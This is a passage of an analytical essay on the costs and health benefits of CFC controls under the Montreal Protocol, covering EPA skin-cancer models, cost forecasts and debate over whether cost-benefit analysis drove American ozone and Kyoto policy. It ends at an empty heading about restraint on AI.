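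The treaty, as the Clinton White House later recounted, provided for regular reviews of the science and technology. Governments used these reviews to tighten it. *The High Cost of Cool*, Lieberman's critical 1994 study for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group in Washington, traces the American steps. In 1990 Congress ordered a complete phase-out of CFC production by 2000. In February 1992 NASA scientists said at a press conference that they expected severe ozone loss over North America that winter. The Senate voted unanimously to urge President Bush to move faster, and the deadline for developed countries became the end of 1995. EPA's 1988 analysis covered cuts of no more than 80 percent, so it did not estimate the costs or benefits of the complete phase-out that followed.

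### What the controls cost

James Hammitt, an economist who had worked on Camm and colleagues' 1986 cost estimates at RAND, later compared two sets of forecasts with marginal costs inferred from market prices (Hammitt 2000, *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*). The marginal cost is what it costs users to avoid the last kilogram of a gas, and a limit raises the gas's price by about that amount. If a limit raises the price of CFC-12 from $1.50 to $5 a kilogram, the marginal cost is about $3.50.

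| Date of forecast | Gas | How the forecast compared with costs inferred from prices |
|---|---|---|
| May 1986 | CFC-11 and CFC-12 | Substantially too high |
| May 1986 | CFC-113 | Modestly too low |
| August 1988 | CFCs in general | Apparently too low |

If Hammitt is right, most of the estimates that circulated during the treaty negotiations overstated the cost of controls, while those EPA used to justify its August 1988 rule understated it.

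The prices are harder to interpret because the United States taxed the main CFCs from 1990, at $1.37 a pound, or about $3 a kilogram. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *CFC Phaseout* puts the tax at about twice the price of the product, and Congress later raised it. The tax belongs in Hammitt's measure because it gave users as much reason to find a substitute as an equal rise in the producer's price. It also sent the Treasury some of the money that producers would otherwise have earned from scarcity, much as EPA had suggested when it considered adding a fee to the quotas. Some of the price rise may not reflect the difficulty of the cuts, because owners of air conditioners knew that production would end in 1995 and had good reason to stock up.

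An article in The American Prospect gives a more favorable account. In 1988 EPA expected a 50 percent cut to cost $3.55 a kilogram. By 1993 it expected a complete phase-out to cost $2.45 a kilogram, and industry had found some substitutes in two years instead of the expected eight or nine. But both dollar figures are forecasts, and they seem to be averages. An average can fall while the marginal cost stays high. If users avoid 90 kilograms at $1 each and the last 10 at $8 each, the average cost is $1.70 and the marginal cost is $8. So EPA could have overestimated the cost of a typical cut and underestimated the cost of the hardest one.

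The cheap cuts often came from firms that found they did not need CFCs. EPA's *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*, a fact sheet, describes electronics makers that switched from CFC solvents to water-based cleaning, or changed their process so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. AT&T aimed to stop using CFCs by the end of 1994 and did so in 1993. A military repair centre had used more than 2 million pounds of CFC solvent a year on missile guidance parts with clearances of a few thousandths of a millimetre, and it almost eliminated that use. EPA would naturally have chosen successes for a fact sheet. Hammitt found that the 1986 forecast was slightly too low for CFC-113, which electronics firms used as a solvent, so the firms that were slowest to change probably had a harder time.

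Machines already in use were the expensive part. A large chiller can run for 25 years, and when CFC production ended, its owner had to find recycled gas, convert the machine or buy another. The new refrigerants also cost more. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) assumed they would cost two to three times as much as CFCs, which were then about $2.25 a kilogram. But newer chillers used less electricity. EPA reports that owners had converted or replaced 45 percent of CFC chillers by 2000 and were saving $480 million a year. That figure does not subtract the price of the equipment, and some owners would have bought more efficient machines anyway.

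EPA chose the cheapest combination of methods for 74 uses, which may also have made its 1988 estimate too low. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) describes a problem with this kind of selection in its review of cost overruns on public projects. Suppose two methods each really cost $2 a kilogram, and engineers are equally likely to estimate each one $1 too high or $1 too low. An analyst who picks the method that looks cheaper will get an estimate of $1 three times out of four and $3 the other time. The engineers' estimates for each method average $2, but the estimates the analyst picks average $1.50, a quarter below the real cost.

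If anything, regulators tend to overestimate costs. Harrington and his co-authors compared forecasts with outcomes for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and found that regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12 and underestimated that of six. For rules that used economic incentives, regulators consistently overestimated the cost per unit. The CFC rule had both quotas and a tax, so an underestimate is surprising. Unexpected innovation explained many of the errors. Another common cause was that rules reduced emissions by less than agencies had forecast, which means the agencies had probably overestimated the benefits too.

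*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) argues that frequent overestimates do not necessarily prove a bias. If nine rules out of ten cost $90 million each and the tenth costs $190 million, a regulator who predicts $100 million every time is right on average but too high nine times out of ten.

The highest cost forecast for the phase-out came from its critics. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* put the cost to refrigeration and air conditioning alone at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade. EPA had estimated that the option closest to the original treaty would cost $21 billion across all industries up to 2075. Even the institute's upper figure is less than 3 percent of the benefits EPA had calculated for that option, so it would hardly have affected the case for acting.

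It could have affected the case for going from a 50 percent cut to a phase-out. EPA had expected about 91,000 extra American deaths under the original treaty. At EPA's average value of about $940,000 for each death prevented, a phase-out that prevented all of them would have been worth about $86 billion more, which is within the institute's cost range for one sector. This comparison is unfair to the phase-out, because the institute's figure includes costs that the original treaty would have imposed anyway. Still, on the 1988 forecast, the benefits of the last half of the cuts did not greatly exceed its costs, and anyone who now thinks they did must believe that EPA greatly overestimated the benefits of the original treaty.

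### From 179 million cancers to 443 million

According to Rubenstein, the 1988 analysis formed the basis for every later comparison of costs and benefits by EPA's ozone office. In the 1990s the calculations grew into the Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework, a computer model that EPA still uses, and the totals also grew. In its fact sheet on the phase-out, EPA projected 295 million fewer nonmelanoma skin cancers over the next century. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol and Human Health* (2015) cited a model estimate of over 300 million fewer skin cancers in the United States.

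People now quote figures from EPA's *Updating the Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework Model* (2020). It estimates that the treaty, as governments later strengthened it, would prevent 443 million American skin cancers, 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cataracts compared with a world without controls. *Estimation of Skin and Ocular Damage Avoided in the United States* (Madronich, Lee-Taylor and colleagues, 2021) presented the same totals in a chemistry journal. EPA funded that study, according to UCAR's *Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits*, and several of the same people worked on both publications, so the two count as one estimate.

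The model first combines the emissions of 16 gases into a single measure of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. It then calculates ozone for each month and latitude:

Ozone in year t = ozone in 1980 + (A / B) × (chlorine in year t − chlorine in 1980)

A is the change in ozone a satellite recorded between 1980 and 1990, and B is the rise in the chlorine measure over the same decade. If ozone at some latitude fell by 3 percent in the 1980s, the model predicts a fall of 30 percent when chlorine has risen ten times as much as it did in that decade. The model calculates lifetime ultraviolet exposure from the ozone loss, then the number of cancers from that exposure, using the same kind of dose-response formula as in 1988.

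A straight line fitted to satellite ozone measurements from the 1980s works well for what actually followed, as chlorine stopped rising in the 1990s. To project a world without CFC controls, the line must be extended far beyond the range of those measurements. EPA stops extending it when the ozone overhead would form a layer only 1 millimetre thick, about a third of the normal amount.

The totals look as if they could stand next to those of 1988, but they measure different things.

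| | 1988 analysis | 2020 model |
|---|---|---|
| Americans counted | Born before 2075 | Born 1890 to 2100 |
| What the total measures | Extra harm without controls | Harm avoided by the strengthened treaty |
| Limit on ozone loss | 50 percent | About two-thirds |
| Skin cancers | 179 million | 443 million |
| Deaths from nonmelanoma cancers | 3.5 million | 0.8 million |
| Deaths from melanoma | 0.2 million | 1.5 million |
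| All skin-cancer deaths | 3.7 million | 2.3 million |

The extra 25 years of births make a large difference because they add people who would live their whole lives under the thinnest ozone. When EPA counted only cases occurring by 2100, the total fell from 443 million to 104 million and deaths fell from 2.3 million to 550,000, so more than three-quarters of the benefit would come after 2100.

In EPA's uncontrolled case, summer ozone collapses after 2065, and EPA writes that beyond that point "we have no confidence in our calculation results". EPA also had to hold the American population constant after 2060 and ozone constant after 2100. The 104 million figure is the better one to quote, although it still includes 35 years after the collapse begins.

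### More cancers but fewer deaths

The 2020 estimate has two and a half times as many cancers as the 1988 estimate, but nearly 40 percent fewer deaths. About 2 percent of the extra nonmelanoma cancers are fatal in the 1988 estimate, compared with about 0.2 percent in the 2020 model.

Part of the difference is that these cancers kill fewer people than EPA had thought. EPA had assumed a death rate of about 1.1 percent without any ozone loss, while the figures that Lee-Taylor and colleagues give for 1980 work out at about 0.4 percent. The rest comes from how the models relate deaths to ultraviolet exposure. In 1988 EPA assumed that a fixed share of squamous-cell cases would be fatal, so deaths rose as fast as cases. The later model uses a separate, much lower coefficient for deaths. If exposure doubled, squamous-cell cases would rise about sixfold (2^2.6 ≈ 6.1) but nonmelanoma deaths by only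 half (2^0.59 ≈ 1.5). It is hard to see why the disease should become so much milder as it becomes more common. The coefficient for squamous-cell cases comes from experiments on hairless mice, and either coefficient could be well off.

If EPA had used the later ratio of deaths to cases in 1988, it would have forecast about 330,000 deaths from the 178 million extra nonmelanoma cancers instead of 3.5 million, and its forecast of all skin-cancer deaths would have fallen to about a seventh of the original. The deaths prevented by the treaty option would still have been worth more than 20 times the cost at a 2 percent discount rate, but less than twice the cost at 6 percent. For the steps beyond the freeze, the value of the deaths prevented at 2 percent would have fallen from about 17 times the cost to between 2 and 3 times. The higher melanoma estimates would raise these benefits. Even so, the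 error in the death ratio is larger than any error in the cost estimates, and correcting it leaves the first steps easily justified and the later ones much closer to break-even.

EPA compared the model with health records and found a good match. For the years around 2010, the model gives 8,200 melanoma deaths a year, compared with 8,800 in federal statistics, and 2,900 nonmelanoma deaths, compared with an outside estimate of 3,000. EPA thinks this agreement should increase confidence in the projections. It does support the model's baseline, but almost all of those deaths would have happened with an undamaged ozone layer, so the match is a poor test of how well the model predicts the additional deaths from a large ozone loss.

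In 1988 EPA expected the original treaty, with its 50 percent cut in CFC production and its halon freeze, to prevent about 98 percent of the extra deaths. In the 2020 model, the original treaty prevents only about 1 million of the 2.3 million, and the amendments prevent the other 1.3 million. With only the 1987 cuts, chlorine would have kept building up and the collapse would have happened about 40 years later.

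One reason for the change is that EPA's 1988 model assumed rising methane and carbon dioxide would partly protect the ozone layer, while the later model calculates ozone from chlorine and bromine alone. That simplification may account for some of the benefit attributed to the amendments. But their benefit is also large over the shorter period. By 2100 they prevent 210,000 of the 550,000 deaths, more than twice as many as EPA had thought were left to prevent.

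### The world avoided

Atmospheric scientists have tested the no-controls baseline with much better models than EPA had. They call the result the "world avoided". *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a future in which production of ozone-depleting gases grew by 3 percent a year, close to the average growth in EPA's 1988 baseline. Its model let chemistry, temperature and winds affect each other, whereas EPA had used a simplified version of a model that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air.

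| Future without controls | Ozone loss at earlier date | Ozone loss at later date |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 1988 | 4.6 percent by 2025 | 50 percent by 2075 (capped) |
| Newman and colleagues | 17 percent by 2020 | 67 percent by 2065 |

The damage in the newer simulation comes sooner and is more severe. The polar ozone holes last all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then drops almost to zero within five years. As the stratosphere changes, more air rises over the tropics and cools this layer until the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole can start there too. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes. EPA missed this kind of loss because it left the Antarctic hole out of its calculations.

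Other groups reached similar results. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* lists several simulations, including one that examined the chemistry of a mid-century collapse and another that ran to 2100. The physical half of EPA's forecast has therefore held up well. If CFC use had grown as EPA assumed, the damage to the ozone layer would have been worse than EPA predicted.

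Newman and colleagues, like most later studies, assumed that CFC use would have grown steadily without the treaty, and better chemistry cannot test that assumption. World output of the two main CFCs was lower in the mid-1980s than in 1974, though American production then rose by more than 10 percent in a single year. It is also hard to believe that governments would have done nothing while a sixth of the world's ozone disappeared by 2020. Without the Montreal Protocol, they would probably have adopted a later, more hurried treaty or a series of national bans. The estimates of harm avoided compare the treaty with permanent inaction, so they exceed its benefit over the most likely alternative. The size of the difference depends on how long governments would have delayed, which nobody can calculate.

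### The sceptics' case

The Competitive Enterprise Institute has been the most persistent critic of the health estimates. In *Doomsday Déjà vu* (1998), Lieberman argued that the threat had turned out to be far less serious than people had said, so the treaty's benefits were much smaller, while its costs were substantial. In *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk* (2002), he criticized EPA's analysis, which valued the benefits of the phase-out at $8 trillion to $32 trillion. His factual objections were that nobody had measured the long-term rise in UV-B that EPA predicted, and that no clear evidence linked ozone loss to the increase in skin cancer.

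He was right to distrust the dollar figure. Even its lower end is more than twice what EPA had claimed for the original treaty in 1988, and any such total depends on the discount rate, the value of a life and the number of future generations included. The lower death rates in EPA's later model are another reason to doubt it.

His objection about UV-B is accurate but proves much less than he thought. In *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*, McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues (2019) used precise instruments at 17 mostly unpolluted sites, from the Arctic to the South Pole. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* summarizes their findings, which show that UV trends from 1996 to 2018 were small or indistinguishable from zero. This matched simulations of a world with the treaty but not of one without it. The measurements begin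 when ozone was near its lowest, so if the treaty worked, UV should not have risen further.

The earlier rise was small too. Lee-Taylor and colleagues estimate that ozone loss had increased the harmful ultraviolet dose at 35 degrees latitude by 4 to 5 percent at its peak. Clouds typically block 20 to 30 percent of ultraviolet light over the continental United States, and the same researchers estimate that haze and soot could block another 10 to 30 percent. Without a long and careful record, changes in either could easily hide a 5 percent rise.

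The same reasoning explains the lack of a link with cancer rates. On EPA's figures, the ozone loss that actually happened will cause at most about 1,000 extra melanomas a year in the United States, peaking around 2036. Doctors were already diagnosing about 63,000 a year by 2010, and changes in sunbathing, screening and the age of the population would hide an effect of that size. Lieberman's evidence is consistent both with CFCs being harmless and with their being dangerous but stopped in time by governments. Measurements of the stratosphere can help decide between these explanations, because ozone fell as chlorine rose and stopped falling at about the time that chlorine stopped rising.

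Lieberman's best point is that EPA counted skin cancers when they supported the CFC rule it wanted, but resisted counting much less speculative ones when they weighed against tightening its smog standard. Ozone near the ground is a pollutant, but it blocks UV-B like any other ozone. When EPA tightened the smog standard in the 1990s, critics calculated that the cleaner air would let through enough ultraviolet light to cause thousands of skin cancers. EPA replied that it could not legally consider this effect. In 1999 a federal court called that reading of the law "bizarre" and ordered EPA to consider it. EPA then said that the effect was too uncertain and probably very small. It may well be small, since 90 to 95 percent of the ozone overhead is in the stratosphere. If all the rest were smog and a rule removed a tenth of it, the total would fall by at most 1 percent.

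A comparison with Australia also gives sceptics some support. Lee-Taylor and colleagues calculate that the average Australian is exposed to 24 percent more harmful ultraviolet light than the average American, assuming clear skies. By the model's formula, Australians should have 1.5 to 2 times as much squamous-cell cancer, but they have six times as much. Skin type, habits and the way doctors diagnose the disease probably account for the rest. The comparison shows how much other factors affect cancer rates, though it does not weaken the evidence that ultraviolet light causes skin cancer. EPA's model holds one of those factors, people's habits, constant for more than a century. *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion*, a 2020 update from the UN's expert panel on the subject, says that worry about the ozone layer probably encouraged investment in sunscreen. It adds that sunlight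 has health benefits, which the estimates of cancers avoided leave out.

The evidence on melanoma remains weak. EPA's model assumes that a 1 percent rise in exposure causes a little over 0.5 percent more melanoma. The first estimate of this coefficient had a stated error of 0.02, which covered only the statistical fit. Other researchers later raised the error to 0.4, which means that melanoma could rise by about 10 to 90 percent if exposure doubled. This uncertainty hardly mattered in 1988, because melanoma accounted for only about 5 percent of the forecast deaths. It now accounts for about 65 percent of the 2.3 million deaths in the current estimate. Leaving melanoma out would reduce that estimate to 800,000.

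## Since 2007: whether cost-benefit analysis explains American policy

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the law professor Cass Sunstein used the CFC estimates to help explain why the United States pressed for strict limits on CFCs in the Montreal Protocol but refused to join the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. He concluded that American decisions largely determined how each treaty fared, and that "a form of purely domestic cost-benefit analysis" drove those decisions. Americans expected benefits far above their costs from the Montreal Protocol and far below their costs from Kyoto.

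Party politics does not explain the difference well. A Republican president who disliked regulation supported the ozone treaty. Under a Democratic president, the Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 for a resolution against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries.

### The two treaties in dollars

Sunstein's figures for Montreal come from EPA's final 1988 analysis. For Kyoto he used a book published in 2000 by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The table gives American benefits and costs in billions of 1985 dollars for Montreal and 1990 dollars for Kyoto.

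| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, with other countries | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto cuts by the United States alone | about 0 | 325 | −325 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does best by not cooperating, although all would gain from a binding agreement. Sunstein denies that ozone was one, because the benefits to the United States of cutting CFCs would have exceeded the costs even if no other country had made cuts. He thinks climate change may well be a prisoner's dilemma, but that Kyoto did not solve it for the United States.

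Kyoto's benefits were small because the treaty would have done little about warming. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to lower the temperature in 2100 by only 0.03°C. It set no limits for China or India, it could not undo past emissions, and it required rich countries only to return their emissions to slightly below 1990 levels. The cost depended on how freely countries could trade emission permits, ranging from $91 billion with worldwide trading to $852 billion with none. The benefits, $12 billion, would have covered less than a seventh of even the lowest cost.

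The Montreal and Kyoto figures are not fully comparable. EPA discounted at 2 percent and let the value of a life rise with income, and Sunstein grants that a lower discount rate can greatly increase the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. But these differences are too small to explain the gap. Even at a 6 percent discount rate, the value of preventing deaths was about 12 times the ozone treaty's cost, while Kyoto's benefits to Americans would have had to be 27 times larger to break even.

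Sunstein's worldwide figures for the ozone treaty are much less favorable. Drawing on a 1997 Canadian study, he estimates about $1.1 trillion in benefits by 2060 and $235 billion in costs, a ratio of about 5. In that calculation, the treaty prevents 333,500 skin-cancer deaths worldwide, less than a tenth of the number EPA expected it to prevent in the United States alone. The main reason is probably that most of the deaths in EPA's forecast come after 2060. A government that looked only as far as 2060 would still have had good reason to sign, though the benefits would not have looked exceptional relative to the costs.

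### Did such figures decide American policy on Kyoto?

Sunstein's claim is about how officials perceived the costs and benefits. He thinks an intuitive sense of them was enough, and does not suppose that senators worked through these sums. This makes the claim more plausible but also harder to test, since almost any decision that officials made after thinking about the consequences would fit it.

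This weaker version is necessary because the Senate passed its resolution before negotiators had agreed on the text of the Kyoto Protocol and about three years before Nordhaus and Boyer published their book. Officials did have other estimates, but these varied widely. An early one from the Clinton administration put the increase at 4 to 6 cents for a gallon of gasoline and $70 to $110 a year for a family's energy bill. The Department of Energy projected that gasoline would rise from $1.39 to $1.91 a gallon. An industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 a year per household, which Sunstein calls wildly inflated. With such a wide range, officials could easily choose an estimate that suited a position they had already taken.

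In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”* (2008), Daniel Magraw disputes the thesis from his experience as a government official from 1992 to 2001. He writes that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in policy on Kyoto. Agencies, he says, took positions according to their legal mandates and values, and then fought over them. He adds that the Congresses of the period were fiercely opposed to regulation, that the Senate had become unwilling to approve environmental treaties, and that the Bush administration had ties to the oil industry and disliked international law.

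Magraw's title comes from a White House ceremony in 2001, where a staff member asked President Bush why he would not sign the treaty. Bush replied that it wouldn't be cool. Magraw heard the story from three people who were there, and they differed on the exact words. He concedes that the reply is consistent with Bush believing the treaty would not work, so it hardly refutes Sunstein. Several of Magraw's other reasons concern the Bush administration, so they cannot explain why every Democrat who voted in 1997 supported the resolution.

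Magraw also rejects cost-benefit analysis. Some of his objections are weak, such as his claim that it cannot deal with harms to third parties because it relies mainly on market prices. Nearly all the benefits in EPA's CFC analysis came from avoiding harms of this kind, and EPA valued them even though there was no market in ozone. He is more persuasive in arguing that nobody should judge Kyoto by itself. Developing countries had refused limits until rich countries showed that they would cut their own emissions, so part of Kyoto's value lay in the agreements that might follow.

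The ozone treaty supports him on this. In EPA's 2020 model, the later amendments prevent more American deaths than the original treaty does, and an analysis of the 1987 text alone would leave out those prevented deaths. In 2007 Sunstein called it a gamble to count on American climate action having such effects. He later gave them more weight, writing in 2012 that American cuts should encourage new technology and action by other countries. By January 2013, according to Legal Planet's *Sunstein on Climate Change* (2013), he had endorsed American action ahead of a global treaty.

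The economists Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and Dinan, also of that office, accepted more of the argument in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008). They agreed that perceived domestic costs and benefits strongly affect whether a country joins a treaty, and they did not question Sunstein's history of the ozone negotiations. But they thought his Kyoto figures left out a main reason for acting. Nordhaus and Boyer had asked experts how likely warming was to destroy a quarter of the world's income, then converted this risk into a much smaller but certain loss. Someone who sees emission cuts as insurance might be willing to pay more than that average loss.

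The State Department defended deep CFC cuts as insurance in November 1986, before anyone had calculated a cost-benefit ratio. If the insurance argument was enough to set policy on CFCs, a table of expected benefits is a poor guide to what officials will support.

Orszag and Dinan also found a problem with Sunstein's suggestion of giving China spare emission permits to sell, so that it would gain by joining. The United States would have to buy some of them, which would worsen its ratio of benefits to costs. If domestic costs and benefits govern American policy, his proposal would make American support less likely.

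### Who gains and who pays

Jonathan Adler, another law professor, doubts that national costs and benefits predict political decisions at all. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, he responds to a related paper by Sunstein about China and the United States. He notes that governments often adopt policies that cost the nation more than they bring in, because the gains go to a few well-organized groups while taxpayers and consumers share the losses. Trade policy has many examples. A few firms with much to lose can also block a policy that would benefit the country.

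On this reasoning, CFC controls should have failed. Three-quarters of the deaths in EPA's forecast were among people who would not be born until 2030 or later and had no lobby in 1987, while a few chemical companies and their industrial customers would have to pay immediately. The controls had a chance because the chemical companies did not fight them as hard as they could have.

Sunstein suggests several reasons why American industry accepted international controls in 1986, when Du Pont publicly supported a worldwide freeze. Chemists had made progress on substitutes, CFCs were not very profitable, the companies cared about their reputation, and American firms hoped to beat foreign ones in the market for replacements. European officials suspected that American producers had already developed the substitutes in secret. Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee, in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*,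 that American industry conspicuously stayed out of the campaign inside the administration to weaken the treaty in the spring of 1987.

This explains why the opposition in Washington could be defeated, but not why the State Department asked for cuts of up to 95 percent. Du Pont had accepted a freeze but no cuts, and it announced only in March 1988, after the Senate had approved the treaty, that it would stop making CFCs.

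Sunstein would probably not regard industry's change of position as a rival explanation. He writes that people judged the treaty's cost to be low partly because industry did not seriously oppose it. That is reasonable, but it means people relied on the attitude of a few companies in place of the national calculation. When companies' attitudes conflict with the national calculation, as Adler thinks they often do, his theory and Sunstein's would predict different policies.

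### Reagan and the economists

Sunstein made a bolder claim about the ozone treaty in *Climate Change* (2012), published in The New York Times soon after he left the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He hoped to persuade Republicans to act on global warming. He wrote that Reagan's economists had found that phasing out the chemicals would cost much less than failing to do so, and that "presented with that analysis, Reagan decided that the issue was pretty clear."

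The first half may be true. The talking points of the Council of Economic Advisers (1987) for the meeting with Reagan on 18 June mention its cost-benefit analysis, so he may well have heard the result. But the paper before him gave no dollar values and supported the further cuts only "in a majority of cases". He wrote in his diary that day that he did not have the answers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the issue was pretty clear. In his statement on signing the ratification in April 1988, he praised the scientific study, the negotiations with business and environmental groups, and the diplomacy. He did not credit his economists in the passages that historians usually quote, though a ceremonial statement is weak evidence of motive.

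Within days, Reiner Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, accused Sunstein of rewriting the history. Grundmann, who studies science and technology at the University of Nottingham, argues that a coalition of atmospheric scientists and officials from EPA, NASA, the State Department and the United Nations won strong controls despite resistance from the White House, whose tactics backfired. He adds that American manufacturers wanted European competitors to face the same rules, and that the European Community stopped resisting after Greens entered the German parliament. He concludes that cost-benefit analysis was not the reason for the ambitious American position.

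Grundmann is right about the position itself, but he goes too far when he says the treaty came about despite Reagan. By 24 June 1987 Reagan had approved the strongest options before him, against the advice of most of his cabinet. Grundmann also cites the fifth chapter of *Ozone Diplomacy*, a history by the American negotiator Richard Benedick, as evidence for his view. But in that chapter Benedick calls the economists' study "a major break" in the dispute, and writes that it dismayed the opponents and helped sway some officials who had stayed out of the dispute.

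### What came first

Officials can use an economic analysis to choose a position, to defend one they already hold, or to justify a decision they have already made. The dates distinguish these uses fairly well.

The cost-benefit analysis did not set the American position. The State Department authorized deep cuts in November 1986, nearly six months before the White House economist Thomas Moore wrote his memorandum. In April 1987, the department was still defending those cuts without citing a cost-benefit ratio, while lower-level officials at several agencies wanted to settle for the 20 percent cut that the Europeans proposed. Negroponte's memorandum to the under secretary for economic affairs, *Negotiations to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, listed arguments to use with the heads of those agencies, including a warning that obstructing a treaty would lead to unilateral American controls.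 It gave no figures for costs or benefits, even though the under secretary's job was economics and the agencies cared a great deal about costs.

EPA's full analysis came too late to explain the decision. EPA published the final version in August 1988, almost a year after the Montreal conference, although Sunstein calls its table a "contemporaneous" account. Senators could have read the December 1987 draft before they unanimously approved the treaty in March 1988, but they are unlikely to have needed it, because 80 of them had called in June 1987 for cuts at least as deep as the treaty's.

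Sunstein also says the White House calculation relied on a forecast of over five million deaths by 2165. That number is not in Moore's memorandum, which first produced the ratio of 100 to 1. In it, Moore estimated that the cuts would prevent just under 1.1 million deaths among people born by 2075. The larger number may come from a later calculation, since the cabinet discussed projections to 2165 in June.

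In the cabinet dispute of May and June 1987, the timing does fit the view that cost-benefit analysis influenced policy. The economists had their result before the first meeting, and opponents of the treaty were demanding to know its costs and benefits. The CEA itself began as a sceptic and ended as a supporter. Benedick's praise for the economists carries some weight because he was a diplomat with little reason to exaggerate their role, whereas participants tend to credit their own profession.

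Even so, in his 2005 testimony he called science the indispensable element in the treaty's success and did not mention the CEA's study. He told the senators that opponents had made themselves ridiculous by proposing hats and sunglasses, and that the backlash from Congress, scientists, the press and the White House itself led to Reagan's decision. He also warned that existing tools of economic analysis could be "deceptive indicators" of risks far in the future. In his book he had described Secretary of State Shultz's intervention as decisive.

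The agencies' positions also suggest that the study had a limited effect. A month after Moore's memorandum, EPA and the State Department were still the only agencies that wanted the further 30 percent cut to be automatic. The study may have kept some agencies that preferred a vote from opposing the cut altogether, but it did not persuade them to support the option Reagan chose.

### The lawsuit, the aerosol ban and the diplomats

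The threat of domestic controls probably did more than the benefit-cost ratio to preserve the State Department's position. EPA faced a court deadline, and senators were holding back their bills only as long as the talks made progress. Officials were therefore choosing between a treaty and American controls that foreign firms would escape, whereas both government analyses compared a treaty with no controls. By EPA's later figures, bringing in other countries added $2.2 trillion to the American benefit at no extra American cost. Even without those figures, it was clear that if American firms had to cut anyway, it was better for everyone to cut.

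This was a calculation of national interest, so it partly supports Sunstein's argument. But the calculation depended on what judges and senators were likely to do, so it would have held almost as well if the benefits had been a hundredth of EPA's estimate.

The aerosol ban of 1978 fits Sunstein's thesis better in some years than in others. In 1982, when forecasts of ozone loss were mild, members of the American delegation said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. In 1983 the government began asking other countries to adopt the same ban, which, as Sunstein notes, would have benefited Americans at almost no new cost. By 1987 the United States had a reason to resist equal percentage cuts, because it had already carried out its ban, but Reagan declined to ask for credit for it. A government trying mainly to limit its own costs would have kept demanding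 that other countries adopt the ban.

The remaining explanation is the influence of the people who wrote the mandate. In his 2003 history of ozone policy, which Sunstein quotes, Edward Parson gives most of the credit for the 50 percent cut to a group of activist American officials. They promoted what Parson calls "an extreme negotiating position" and held to it for months against growing opposition at home and abroad. Richard Smith (2010), a senior State Department official at the time, recalls that Benedick headed the contentious interagency process and steered the position through it. The 50 percent figure was a compromise between the American proposal of a 95 percent cut and the European preference for a freeze.

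Parson's explanation fits the dates best. It accounts for an ambitious position that predated the benefit-cost ratio and that most other agencies never fully shared. It explains how a small group of officials could hold out for so long only when combined with the lawsuit and industry's change of mind. It is also compatible with the CEA having mattered, because officials who have taken an extreme position need help when the cabinet reviews it.

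### The European comparison

The European Community was the main opponent of deep cuts, although European governments should have wanted a strong treaty too if national costs and benefits determine policy. Their citizens were also mostly light-skinned, and their chemical companies could develop substitutes. EPA estimated that the benefits for the United States were about 170 times the costs. A country with a tenth of the benefits and ten times the costs would still have had benefits 70 percent larger than its costs.

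Sunstein explains this by the costs Europeans perceived. CFC exports earned Britain foreign currency, and Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers, had great influence on the British government. He suggests that European governments may have misunderstood their own costs and benefits. He cites no European estimate of the deaths a treaty would prevent, and Benedick mentions none in his testimony. Benedick told the senators that the Community relied largely on data from a few companies, whose executives often served on official delegations. His team once came across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

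The contrast between American and European policy is better evidence for Adler's view than for the view that the American estimates made the difference. The United States had estimates and the European Community apparently did not, but the Americans had adopted their position before they had any dollar figures, and foreign governments had attended the 1986 workshops on EPA's forecasts. In Europe, the producers opposed cuts and the governments followed their lead. Imperial Chemical Industries later saw a market in substitutes, and by 1990 the Community was calling for a complete phase-out.

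### What the documents leave open

The documents best support the view that the American analysis helped the treaty's supporters defend their position. It gave them an answer when other agencies attacked that position as too expensive, and it kept the CEA from siding with the opponents. How much this mattered to the outcome is uncertain. The National Security Archive infers from the timing that the study "must have also played a major role" in Reagan's decision. The Archive lists other influences from the same few days. John Whitehead, Shultz's deputy, sent the White House chief of staff a letter on the evening of the meeting that went through every option, and Benedick thought it had a notable effect. The Iran-Contra hearings had weakened the administration's conservatives. Reagan had also had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987, and some scholars have speculated that this made him take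 the subject personally.

The most useful missing evidence would be a detailed record of what the CEA's chairman, Beryl Sprinkel, told Reagan on 18 June and how Reagan responded. The White House chose not to publicize the decision, so Reagan did not have to announce his reasons. The calculations behind the phrase "in a majority of cases" would also help, because they would show how strong the economic case for the further cut looked to the cabinet. In his remark about the study, Benedick did not name the officials on the sidelines, so it is hard to check whether the study changed the advice any of them gave.

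## What the CFC analysis suggests about restraint on AI

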